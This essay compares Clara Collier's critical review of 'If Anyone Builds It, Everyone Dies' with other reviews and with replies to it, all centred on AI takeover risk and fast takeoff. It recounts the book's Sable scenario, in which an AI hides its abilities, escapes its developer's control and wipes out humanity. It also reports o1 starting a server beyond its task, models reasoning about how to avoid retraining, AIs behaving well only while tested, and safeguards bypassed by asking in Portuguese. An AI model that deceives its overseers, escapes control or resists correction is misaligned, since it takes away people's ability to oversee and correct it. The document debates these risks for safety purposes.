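# Clara Collier's review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and how it compares with the book's other reviews

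## The book and Collier's case against it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans collectively at essentially all mental tasks. It came out in September 2025 and was on the *New York Times* bestseller list within weeks. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) under another name in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but he soon came to think that building one would be a catastrophe. Soares joined in 2014 and is now MIRI's president.

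The same month, the magazine *Asterisk* ran Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a long and unfavourable review. Collier worries about superintelligence herself, but she argues that Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the premises their conclusion depends on, and that the argument they do print is incoherent.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", with anything like today's understanding of AI, every human being will die. They do not say when superintelligence will arrive, and they allow that people might one day learn to build it safely. They think the result of a takeover is easy to predict even though its date and manner are not, just as anyone can predict that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat a human opponent without knowing which moves it will play.

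The book begins with how companies make AI. A modern system consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds the system an input, checks the output against the right answer and adjusts each weight slightly to make that answer more likely. It repeats this billions of times. The book compares this to giving a plant soil, water and sunlight without knowing much about photosynthesis, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains. It describes AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers who grow a system this way cannot tell from the weights how it will behave in a new situation, and they cannot write a goal directly into it.

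So they can shape its goals only from outside, by rewarding behaviour. Researchers call making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend *alignment*, and Yudkowsky and Soares think rewarding behaviour is almost certain to fail at it. Their favourite comparison is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but those ancestors passed on a liking for sweetness, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. An AI that learned to win people's approval might likewise find, once it had more power than in training, that the easiest way to get the signs of approval was to drug people into expressing happiness. Or it might have picked up some preference that nobody would have thought of.

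Yudkowsky and Soares also expect such an AI to try hard. They describe a test in which o1, an OpenAI model, had to break into computer systems and retrieve files. A programmer's mistake had left one of the servers off. The model found an open port, started the server and finished the task, though nobody had trained or asked it to start servers. They argue that training for success favours systems that act as though they want to succeed.

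The book argues that a superintelligence would therefore not need malice to cause human extinction. Most people wish orangutans well but clear their forests anyway, because they want the land. A superintelligence with its own goals would have uses for the matter and energy that humans live on, and a reason to get rid of the one species that might switch it off or build it a rival. Humans would lose, the book argues, because the superintelligence would think faster, copy itself almost instantly, and be able to pay or blackmail people to act for it in the physical world.

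The last step in the book's argument is that AI developers can't rely on learning from failure, as engineers usually do with hard problems. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test," Yudkowsky and Soares write. Developers can experiment on weaker systems for as long as they like, but if the first AI able to take over the world has the wrong goals, it will do so, and nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

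Chapters seven to nine turn this into a story. A fictional company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on hard mathematics for sixteen hours across 200,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used to train and run AI. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, which made a film version, gives the details. Sable holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to avoid attention, escapes Galvanic's control, and gathers resources and copies of itself until, after a global pandemic, humanity is wiped out. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, says that the story deliberately follows an especially slow and comprehensible course of events, and that Galvanic could just as plausibly have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

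### The halt they propose

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt because, if all this is right, companies can't make superintelligence safe by being careful, and a country can't protect itself by banning it at home. Governments would gather the chips that can train or run more powerful AI in places where observers from several treaty powers can monitor them. Nobody knows how much computing power would be fatal, so Yudkowsky and Soares propose a low limit that would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

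They defend the number in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, also on the website. Nine of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few private people. They accept that too low a limit would hamper some interesting projects, because they think too high a limit would kill everyone. They also want to ban research into more efficient AI, because better algorithms would need fewer chips and could evade monitoring. If a country outside the treaty insisted on building a large datacenter, they say the members should offer it membership on equal terms. If it refused, the members should destroy the datacenter by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional airstrike, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. People could keep using today's chatbots. Medical AI could be exempt under supervision, according to a passage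 from their online material that Max Harms quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review.

Two months after the book appeared, MIRI's governance researchers worked the idea out in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the total arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so some existing models had already exceeded the ceiling. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips through supply chains, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers.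 The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would impose costs on industry and mean giving up useful AI, and that the political will for it does not exist.

### Where Collier stands

Collier is the editor in chief of *Asterisk*, which its *About* page calls the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area. A nonprofit publishes it with money from donors, subscribers and the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *Obelus — Asterisk*, Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $1,134,769 in May 2024 under its programme on global catastrophic risks. It described the magazine as a quarterly on topics related to effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

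Collier also calls herself a rationalist, which places her in the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. She says she cannot guess how the book will strike newcomers, its intended readers. She has read the earlier versions of the argument and finds this one more accessible but "significantly less coherent".

### The missing premise

Collier's review starts from MIRI's older account of how AI would become dangerous, which Yudkowsky set out mostly between 2005 and 2008. The account centres on the intelligence explosion, or "FOOM", a feedback loop in which AI gets good enough at AI research to improve AI, the improved AI is even better at the research, and superintelligence soon follows. A single AI ends up surpassing all humans combined, and whatever values its programmers gave it warp beyond recognition along the way.

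Collier calls this probably the most controversial premise among people who take superintelligence seriously. Many people now working on AI safety expect AI to match or exceed human intelligence, and many think such systems could take over the world. They are much less convinced that one AI will suddenly leave everyone else behind. Even proponents of AI 2027, a scenario she regards as fairly extreme, expect several competing AIs to become more capable and power-seeking over a period of years, which would give people many chances to catch them at it.

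In the published review, Collier bases her argument on fast takeoff, a rapid move from below-human to above-human ability on most or all intellectual tasks. An earlier version referred to the intelligence explosion instead. A fast takeoff could have a cause other than self-improvement. Her argument depends on the discontinuity itself, a jump in capability so large that experience with earlier systems is a poor guide to the next one. Without that jump, she finds it very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. Yet by her count the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and spends whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want.

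She does not think readers can be expected to supply the missing argument themselves. AI has improved fast, but along fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate the resources used to train a model to how well it performs. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier thinks it has already spent plenty of time there. In response to the earlier version, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and she printed his answer along with her disagreement.

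Collier argues that the chip policy depends on the same premise. Watching anyone who owns nine GPUs makes sense if the danger will come from a single superintelligence that other systems can neither monitor nor counter, and that can improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware hardly matters. Someone who expects many AIs of gradually rising ability has little reason to accept any of that. She writes that the more mainstream safety organisations see MIRI's position as giving up valuable work for policies that governments could not carry out and that would wreck the world economy if they did.

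### One shot, or several

Collier accepts that it is almost impossible to solve a hard technical problem with no chance to learn from mistakes, but she denies that Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that we are in that position. She argues that their "one shot" rests on an unstated claim that today's AIs differ so much from the coming superintelligence that studying them can teach us nothing about it.

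Most people in the field are instead gradualists, who expect AI to improve continuously enough for people to learn from weaker systems before facing dangerous ones. That is why they do experiments at all. If they are right, people can survive a method's failure on one generation of AI, and researchers can fix it before the next. Collier argues that humanity would get more than one shot even if progress were "relatively fast", so long as it was continuous.

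Yudkowsky and Soares compare the optimists to alchemists promising to turn lead into gold, people who do not respect the difficulty of what they are attempting. Collier thinks that this mistakes the disagreement. The two sides hold different empirical beliefs about how AI capabilities will grow and what it will take to control them, and a book that wanted to settle the matter would have to argue about those. (She adds in a footnote that the authors are wrong about alchemists as well, whose texts were full of painfully specific laboratory procedure.)

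### An old conclusion about a new technology

Yudkowsky first reached his conclusions with hand-written programs in mind. Like mainstream researchers at the time, he expected little of deep learning, the method of training large networks of weights that all the leading systems now use. He has since admitted that this was a mistake. Collier gives him credit for that, but she is troubled that nothing in the core of MIRI's story has changed even though the architecture, the training methods and the requirements for progress have all turned out differently from what he imagined.

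Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would behave in the same way however people built it. Collier asks why, in that case, they spend so much of the book on particular systems. In the second chapter, they say we should expect alien values because AI is grown and not crafted. But Yudkowsky also expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI. He thought then that an AI's values would change suddenly and radically as it improved itself into superintelligence, and Soares still held this view as recently as 2022. If that argument is sound, the technique used to build today's weaker systems is irrelevant to the danger.

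If the technique does matter, some of it may weaken the book's argument. Developers train the most capable AI systems on text that humans wrote, which carries human values and ways of thinking. When these systems have acted against people's interests, Collier finds the reasons quite easy to understand. Chatbots flatter users into dependency because flattery keeps people engaged, and engagement makes money. The book's example of an AI developing in an alien way is "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a *New York Times* journalist's marriage and flew into a jealous rage when it failed. Collier remarks that a jealous ex-girlfriend is hardly incomprehensible. Developers have also learned to prevent such episodes reasonably well. When she wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare.

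Collier objects that Yudkowsky and Soares base a warning about the future on the faults of present systems and never mention the well-known remedies. She does not conclude that these remedies have solved the problem. If Yudkowsky and Soares replied that techniques that worked on a small model in 2023 may not work on far more capable and autonomous ones, she would agree.

From this she argues more broadly that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". The best reason to expect extraordinarily advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI exists and keeps improving, so the book has to use current systems as evidence. But it treats them as worthless evidence on whether anyone can learn from them how to make AI safe. Chapter five, on why an AI with alien values would kill everyone, uses no evidence of this kind. It says that a future full of flourishing people is no more likely to suit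 strange purposes than humans are to make sure that their houses contain a prime number of stones, and remarks that the chapter could end there. It then answers five objections, including that humans might be useful to an AI, trade with it or make good pets. Collier finds some of the answers good and others less so, but she is more struck that people were already making all five objections in 2008. She calls the book "a regression" for answering them again instead of the critics who have appeared since.

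### "Details matter"

The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, who also take the risk seriously, recommended the book to general readers although they were less certain of its thesis. Collier understands the temptation to welcome anything that gets the public to think about AI risk, but she answers that "details matter." Two people who both fear an AI takeover may still see a need for quite different research and laws, depending on whether they expect one sudden superintelligence or a succession of systems they can study and play off against each other. In her view, readers persuaded by the book have accepted the sudden-superintelligence scenario, and with it the chip limit, without seeing an argument for that scenario.

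Collier ends by recommending Yudkowsky's old blog posts to anyone who wants to know why he expects everyone to die. The posts are long, and she warns that their style can put people off, but they contain the argument that the book skips. For example, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over FOOM in a long series of posts, now collected in a book with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate and Yudkowsky's technical report on how fast a takeoff might go. Collier disagrees with MIRI's full argument too, but acknowledges that it makes sense on its own terms.

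## Scott Alexander and others who recommended the book despite disagreeing with it

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, recommends the book. Like Collier, though, he has trouble with the step in its argument where one dangerous AI suddenly appears.

Scott Alexander helped publicise the book before he reviewed it. In July 2025 he told his readers that pre-orders would create buzz, and said he was a little surprised by the endorsements from Stephen Fry, Ben Bernanke, a former undersecretary of Homeland Security and others. An unofficial archive of his blog reprints the notice on its page *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

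Alexander's review came out before Collier's. An audio version, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), appeared on 12 September, four days before the book. Collier refers to his recommendation in her review.

### Alexander's review

Alexander begins his review with an exchange from the year before, when he was choosing AI safety projects to fund. He asked MIRI why he should give it money when other groups had many Harvard graduates, or the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as their spokesman. MIRI answered that it had "moral clarity".

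Alexander counts himself among the majority in AI safety who are "uncertain and confused and looking for least-bad incremental solutions". They expect AI to be an exciting technology with a "5 or 15 or 30 percent" chance of turning against humanity catastrophically. They also worry about less violent outcomes, such as humanity fading into the background as kings and nobles did. Alexander finds MIRI cagey about its own estimate of the chance of extinction but guesses that it is around 95 to 99 percent.

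The incrementalists want to keep AI companies honest and transparent, help responsible ones (Alexander names Anthropic) stay in the race, and pay for research on AI goals and on how AIs interpret commands. They think too long a delay would also be risky. They expect to understand the threat better and have more public support when dangerous AI is closer, and they will decide then what to do. As Alexander tells it, MIRI thinks this is like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. It doesn't expect a warning clear enough to justify waiting, so it wants to ban all research on AI capabilities now.

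Alexander thinks the basic case for worry is simple. Developers don't know how to give an AI specific goals, and so far a surface layer of compliance has been enough because AI has been too weak for the mistakes to matter. But AI is getting smarter, and it might one day displace humans as humans displaced less intelligent animals. This is a much better argument that AI might displace us than that everyone would die, as the book's title claims, because an AI whose goals differ somewhat from what its makers intended need not have goals that require everyone's death. Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply the missing step by arguing that a superintelligence would want the matter and energy that people live on. Alexander's view is roughly that this argument is plausible but far from certain.

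Alexander's least favorite part of the book is the story of Sable, which he says sounds like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He isn't sure whether Yudkowsky and Soares told it badly or started from different assumptions. He admits he doesn't see why they expect a single AI to go from harmless to dangerous without anyone noticing.

Raymond Arnold, who helps run the rationalist forum LessWrong, answers the complaint in *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book. He says he doesn't know what Alexander expected a story with an actual superintelligence to look like. In Arnold's view, Yudkowsky and Soares went out of their way to write one of the least fantastical versions possible. Every technology Sable uses has some existing example, and its abilities grow about as much as they would if present trends continued. Galvanic would have run Sable on less hardware first, but AI companies normally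 scale up by a large multiple from one run to the next. Arnold adds that every view of the future is wild, because either some long-running exponential trends stop for unclear reasons or they continue and strange things happen.

That is a fair answer to someone who finds superintelligence itself too fanciful, but Alexander doesn't, and AI 2027 includes it too. He can't follow the unnoticed jump, and a large increase in hardware doesn't explain why nobody at Galvanic would see the danger coming. His difficulty here is very close to Collier's objection that the argument is missing a premise. She treats this as a failure of the whole argument, whereas he treats it as a weakness in one part of a book he otherwise admires.

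Alexander calls it "an impressive book" and says he would be comfortable recommending it to ordinary people as an introduction. The unofficial archive preserves these passages on its page *Eliezer*. He writes that Yudkowsky, at his worst, digresses at length about the stupidity of everyone who disagrees with him, and he credits Soares with tempering this and making the book respectful of its readers' time and intelligence. Collier found the book more accessible but less coherent. The two judgements are compatible, since leaving out the hardest step can make an introduction easier to read.

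### The fan fiction precedent

Alexander also has a personal reason to hesitate before second-guessing Yudkowsky on publicity. About fifteen years ago, Yudkowsky decided to help AI safety by writing the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Alexander was among those who gently suggested that this might not be the best use of time for almost the only person working full-time on the problem. He now thinks they could hardly have been more wrong. Hundreds of thousands of people read it, and he still meets MIT students who work on AI safety and privately admit that they do so because of the fan fiction. He reckons that, at the salaries AI companies now pay, the story brought Yudkowsky a few billion dollars' worth of free labour.

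The anecdote is a good reason for Alexander to distrust his instincts about what will reach people, but it is weaker evidence that this book will succeed. The fan fiction drew gifted students into a research field, where they could spend years finding out what they thought. Collier similarly observes that most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of Yudkowsky in one way or another, and that most of them have important disagreements with MIRI. His writing introduced them to the subject without settling their views, which is what Alexander hopes an introduction will do. But most people who read a bestseller about AI will not read the replies to it, and Yudkowsky and Soares want those people to support a treaty.

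Alexander remarks that each camp sincerely believes its position and also, "coincidentally", believes it makes better publicity. The incrementalists think moderation keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-group-tested language and might rise up against AI if someone put the case plainly. Alexander doesn't say that a blunt message is better publicity than a careful one. Neither side has had to choose between what it believes and what it thinks will work, which should make an outsider slightly suspicious of both.

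### Alexander on Collier's review

In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For October 2025* (2025), Alexander linked to Collier's review, which he described as "mostly negative", as well as to the arguments about it and Yudkowsky's response to that line of criticism. He thought that all the reviews, positive and negative, were useful in some way, except the one in the *New York Times*, which he called remarkably bad. He didn't say which of Collier's points he accepted or answer her objection to recommending the book. An earlier post, Open Thread 399, had directed readers to two comments by Yudkowsky on Alexander's own review, one about when governments could lift a ban and the other about the "parallel scaling" in the Sable story.

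At least one person read the book because of Scott Alexander's review. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by someone who doesn't identify as a rationalist and had not thought much about AI risk. This reviewer already read Alexander's blog, though, and isn't typical of the general public that MIRI wants to reach.

### Other favourable verdicts

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares much more than Alexander does. He would add "probably" before "dies" in the title but otherwise agrees with it. He thinks the book gives the best long explanation of why everyone would die, in a form that newcomers can follow, although he notes that he isn't in its target audience and finds it hard to judge how the book affects them. He calls his own review "highly positive" in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,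 which also reports early ratings of 4.8 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. Those ratings came from people who bought the book in its first weeks, many of whom presumably already knew of Yudkowsky.

Buck Shlegeris disagrees with the book much more, but he would still happily recommend it to lay readers and hopes that more people read it. He runs Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have bad goals. He thinks the first two parts are the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but he found the third part "pretty bad" and would probably tell people to skip it. He says Yudkowsky and Soares fail to address counterarguments he considers crucial and make poor recommendations. They did not persuade him of their thesis, partly because he expects the years before superintelligence to offer many chances to reduce the risk.

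Shlegeris's advice to skip the third part is more drastic than it sounds. Readers who skip it would come away believing that AI companies might build something that kills everyone, but they would miss the argument that humanity gets only one shot, and so can't prevent this by learning gradually, as well as the worldwide halt the book proposes in response. Collier would probably object less to that shorter book, but the people Shlegeris hopes will read it will be buying the full version.

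Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, thinks the book is overconfident but needed. Kelsey Piper, by contrast, focuses on whether the book is right in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025). She writes that when a book claims we will all die if tech companies succeed, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct, however tempting it is to reflect on the author or the cultural moment. Collier would agree, since she says she cares less about whether the book raises awareness of the risk than about whether its arguments are solid.

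### Whether the details can wait

The writer Aella, who is Soares's partner, was impatient with the book's sympathetic critics and compared them to people quibbling over a warning that an asteroid is coming. In her view, if the asteroid is coming, errors in the description hardly matter compared with getting people to look up.

The comparison works only if everyone who believes the warning wants roughly the same thing done. Collier objects that this isn't true of AI, and Alexander's own figures support her. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent might reasonably decide to destroy another country's datacenter even at the risk of nuclear retaliation, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose if all else fails. At 5 or 15 percent, and given that delaying AI also has dangers, the same strike would be much harder to justify. Both governments would be worried about AI, so a campaign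 that only made them worried would not help them choose a policy.

Arnold's case for supporting the book is better than the asteroid argument. He is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares but thinks their title is probably true. Of the complaints he has heard, he sympathizes most with the one closest to Collier's, that Yudkowsky and Soares could have argued a more careful thesis and that it matters a lot not to mislead people about the details. He replies that anyone who thinks so should argue for the more careful thesis in public. He would welcome someone making the case that everyone *probably* dies and that it is hard to know.

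Arnold also separates criticism he finds useful from criticism he doesn't. He imagines a book from the 1950s called *Nuclear War Would Kill Us All*, whose claim he thinks would have been wrong. In his view, a critic who explained that nuclear war would ruin civilisation without killing everybody would have done a valuable service, but one who scolded the author for exaggerating would have been an "obnoxious pedant". The analogy doesn't fit Collier's review well, because her correction would change what people should do, while the nuclear one wouldn't change much. If AI improves continuously, there is useful safety research to do on present systems, and less reason to stop everything first.

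Arnold partly answers that too. He considers the view that a halt should come later, because somewhat more advanced AI could help researchers make progress on alignment. He argues that even people who hold this view have no reason not to start pushing for a global moratorium now, since it would take years to negotiate. This argument only addresses people who want a halt eventually. Others would rather go ahead than pause, because they think that AI-assisted alignment is reasonably likely to succeed and that coordinating is easier now, while the leading companies are relatively small. Arnold lists their argument among the serious ones against shutting everything down.

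His article also contains a good example of Collier's principle. He suggests that Shlegeris may have come up with AI control by stepping outside MIRI's way of seeing the problem. Control means getting useful work from AI systems that might have bad goals while making it hard for them to do serious damage. It makes much more sense if dangerous abilities develop gradually than if one system suddenly outclasses all human precautions. Arnold defends the book and strongly disagrees with some of the assumptions in Redwood's plan, but he thinks methods of this kind might help to buy time.

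Arnold concedes that the book also leaves out something important. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should at least have mentioned their own work on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct its goals. MIRI ran workshops on it with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody came up with a really good idea. The book's online material describes this, and Arnold thinks a pointer to it would have helped readers see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident. He still believes in the book, partly because he thinks it might work. The number of endorsements from people in national security surprised him.

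Few of the book's defenders say that accuracy doesn't matter. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, "absolutely" agrees with Collier that details matter and is glad that people online have been arguing about everything from scaling laws to the speed of neurons. He thinks Alexander and Wildeford explored their disagreements with the book reasonably well while keeping the big picture in view, and he was disappointed that Collier, in his opinion, did not.

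## Replies to Collier and the dispute over sudden jumps in AI capability

Most people who publicly replied to Collier thought she had misread what the book assumes. The longest reply came from Max Harms, a novelist who works on alignment at MIRI. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, he argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Collier responded on LessWrong, gave up part of her objection and defended the rest.

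Mowshowitz called Collier's review "very disappointing" in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and said that answering it felt like arguing with a phantom, since the AI in the book's story doesn't FOOM. He reports that Rob Bensinger of MIRI considered it one of the lowest-quality reviews. Mowshowitz judged it less harshly, saying that other reviews were worse, but he had expected more of *Asterisk*.

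The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish was more divided. He didn't think Collier could have stated Yudkowsky and Soares's view in a way they would recognise, but he thought she was close to a criticism he would make. Like her, he thinks Yudkowsky's prediction about the village idiot and Einstein has turned out quite wrong, so people might get to use AI systems that aren't yet strongly superhuman to help with alignment research. Wildeford had found the book overconfident but called Collier's focus on FOOM a large distraction. The economist Tyler Cowen included her review in a post of links, alongside a negative one by the philosopher Will MacAskill. Mowshowitz took this as Cowen's way of dismissing the book without naming it.

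### From FOOM to discontinuity

Harms quotes the review as it first appeared, and *Asterisk* has since changed several of the sentences he objects to. Collier originally called the intelligence explosion a key plank of MIRI's story and "load-bearing for everything that follows" in the book. She now calls fast takeoff the key plank, and the remark about everything that follows is gone. She also originally wrote that the "one shot" argument assumes present AIs are too unlike "the thing on the other side of FOOM" for today's work to matter. The current version refers to superintelligence instead. This edit leaves most of what Harms disputes, because he doesn't think Yudkowsky considers present research worthless.

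Harms goes through Wildeford's summary of the book's argument to test whether the argument requires FOOM. He finds that the claims about alien minds and the pursuit of power don't depend on how fast AI improves, and he guesses that Collier thinks speed matters to the claim that people get only one shot.

Harms also thinks Collier ties an intelligence explosion too closely to a single dominant AI. Several AIs could take off roughly in parallel, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right moment. Collier traced the chip policy to a belief in one such AI that can improve its code until hardware hardly matters, but Harms has never heard anyone at MIRI seriously say that hardware will be irrelevant. He also doesn't see how monitoring chips would wreck the world economy, since people could keep the AI they have and would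 lose only the gains from its successors.

Harms also complains that Collier treats "continuous" as though it meant "slow". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even that would be extremely fast by historical standards. AI 2027 forecasts an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends, so years of predictable progress are weak evidence that no explosion is coming.

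Clara Collier conceded much of this. She wrote that she had tried in various drafts to distinguish FOOM, fast takeoff and discontinuity, and had then chosen the most extreme wording, which she now agreed was inaccurate. She still thought the book's scenario makes no sense without "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI of roughly human generality and the systems before it. In her view, Yudkowsky and Soares are mistaken in believing that their story doesn't need one.

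In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a hard question whether AI will level off on the way to superintelligence. Their best guess is that intelligence has threshold effects, but they say their argument doesn't depend on this. They kept Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario, fairly close to human ability partly to show that an AI need not become superintelligent quickly to be extremely dangerous.

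### What is new about Sable

Collier described Sable as an AI that "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape. Other LessWrong users thought this was wrong, and one went through her description almost sentence by sentence.

Some of the corrections hold up. Yudkowsky and Soares state that Sable's thoughts are not unprecedented, because in 2024 researchers had already caught models reasoning about how to avoid retraining. Collier also wrote that Sable develops "neuralese", or reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words, but Galvanic's engineers built that in. She attributed Sable's advantage to one technical breakthrough, when the story has three. Her critic argued that three at once is normal, saying that OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to its reasoning models combined the use of software tools, training on hard problems with room to write out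 intermediate steps, and large amounts of AI-generated data.

Collier accepted that she should have been more specific about neuralese. She had been thinking of a later passage, in which Sable's concepts drift so far from human ones that Galvanic can no longer monitor its thoughts. Another participant pointed out that this supports her argument equally well, since Sable becomes more capable and harder to oversee in the same step. Collier also noted that Sable deliberately steers its own training to become better at solving problems, which no earlier model in the book can do. Her sharpest critic agreed that this was a new capability.

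Sable improves itself before it escapes, but only to a limited degree. Harms is right that nothing like an intelligence explosion happens until Sable controls the planet. Sable considers one earlier but decides against it because it doesn't yet know how to make a much smarter version of itself keep its goals. Bensinger says that the overnight run and Sable's leap in ability on new tasks were based on the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model that had recently attempted a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI. A leap of that size is therefore realistic enough, but o3 only got better at puzzles, while Sable's improvement also lets it defeat the people watching it, which the plot requires.

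Collier's better question is why, if Sable only does more intensely what o1 and Claude 3.7 did, the lessons from those models wouldn't help the people watching it to contain it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies had held the earlier models back with "clever tricks", which fail once an AI's capabilities are deep enough. Collier thinks this settles the outcome merely by calling the capabilities deep and the solutions shallow. She asks how anyone could tell a deep solution from a shallow one, and also why all the copies of Sable stay loyal to one another.

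Her critic's stronger argument also appears in the book. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting round the refusals by asking in Portuguese. The book gives many such cases of safeguards failing in ways their designers hadn't foreseen, and he saw no reason to expect safeguards to work better on a smarter system. Collier replied that plenty of safeguards have worked, and that developers had mostly fixed the important failures afterwards, had caused them by chasing engagement, or could have fixed them with a little effort. She saw that record as a reason to worry about lazy or greedy companies rather than as evidence that the technical problem is too hard.

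### One critical try

Collier suspected that her real disagreement with Harms was over whether gradual progress gives people more than one attempt. Harms had compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers detect late. Everything engineers have learned about spacecraft would help them deflect it, but they would still have only one attempt. He thinks practice on weaker AIs also helps, but that they pose a related and probably easier problem. The "It" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence *capable of taking over the world*, and nobody would survive a failure with one.

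Collier answered that this is true by definition and leaves out the part that needs arguing. However intelligent an AI is, it may need data and slow physical experiments to overcome some obstacles to taking over the world. Its success would also depend on the people and other AIs opposing it. She therefore expects a wide range of capability in which AI outperforms human experts but still couldn't defeat humanity, and she thinks a lot depends on what people do while AI is in that range.

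The dispute is over two claims that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separated in his 2024 essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. One is that there will be a first moment when AI could disempower humanity if it tried, so people's survival will depend on its goals. The other is that people can't learn enough in safer conditions to be confident about that moment. The first can be true without the second. For example, the moon landing worked the first time because engineers had learned enough from lower-stakes tests.

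Harms is right about the first claim. If AI keeps improving, it will reach that moment even if it gets there slowly, and Collier's phrase "more than one shot" is accurate only for the systems that come before. But the book's conclusion also depends on the second claim. Shlegeris pressed Yudkowsky on that claim in August 2025, a month before the book came out, in the comments on MIRI's essay *The Problem*.

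Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a city raising a dragon. What the citizens learn from the baby dragon has to work the first time they apply it to a dragon that can burn the city down. This holds even if the dragon takes ten years to mature or there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all the risk, but said Yudkowsky was making the much stronger claim that the lessons will *probably* fail to carry over. He noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He also saw no strong reason why AIs would start plotting against people at the same level of ability at which they could succeed. If they start plotting well before they reach that level, researchers can study it in systems too weak to do much harm and try out remedies. If they start well after, people will have very capable AIs that aren't plotting and can help with the next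 generation. He claimed only that the dragon analogy doesn't refute these arguments, not that they were robust.

Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical example, using invented numbers, in which two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and imagine another six in advance, which leaves six surprises. If the surprises cause a third of the researchers' solutions to fail, everyone dies. He thought real companies would be nowhere near that careful. His conclusion assumes that a single failed solution is fatal. One participant objected that good safeguards overlap, so an AI would have to get past every monitor.

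Another participant gave what I think is the best reason why going slowly may not be enough. They compared AI to a satellite that has separate software for testing and for launch, and that engineers may test only in test mode. A capable AI might be able to tell whether a chance to take over is real, so it could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. Shlegeris agreed that this is what makes the transition frightening, and said the aim should be to reach it with AIs that aren't working against us. That would help a great deal if developers could be sure they had done it.

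An AI that improved steadily for twenty years could still behave well only while it is weak, so I think Collier goes too far when she says the book's argument requires a radical discontinuity. The argument requires some difference between the last safe system and the first dangerous one that researchers can't study in advance, and a jump in capability is only one way such a difference could arise.

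She makes a stronger point when she asks Yudkowsky and Soares to argue for that difference, and she credits Shlegeris's review, *i enjoyed most of iabied*, with helping her express it. Shlegeris is very sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But superintelligence may arrive decades from now, after researchers have had long experience with powerful AI, and he says the book contains almost nothing on why that wouldn't change the outcome. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly asks what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

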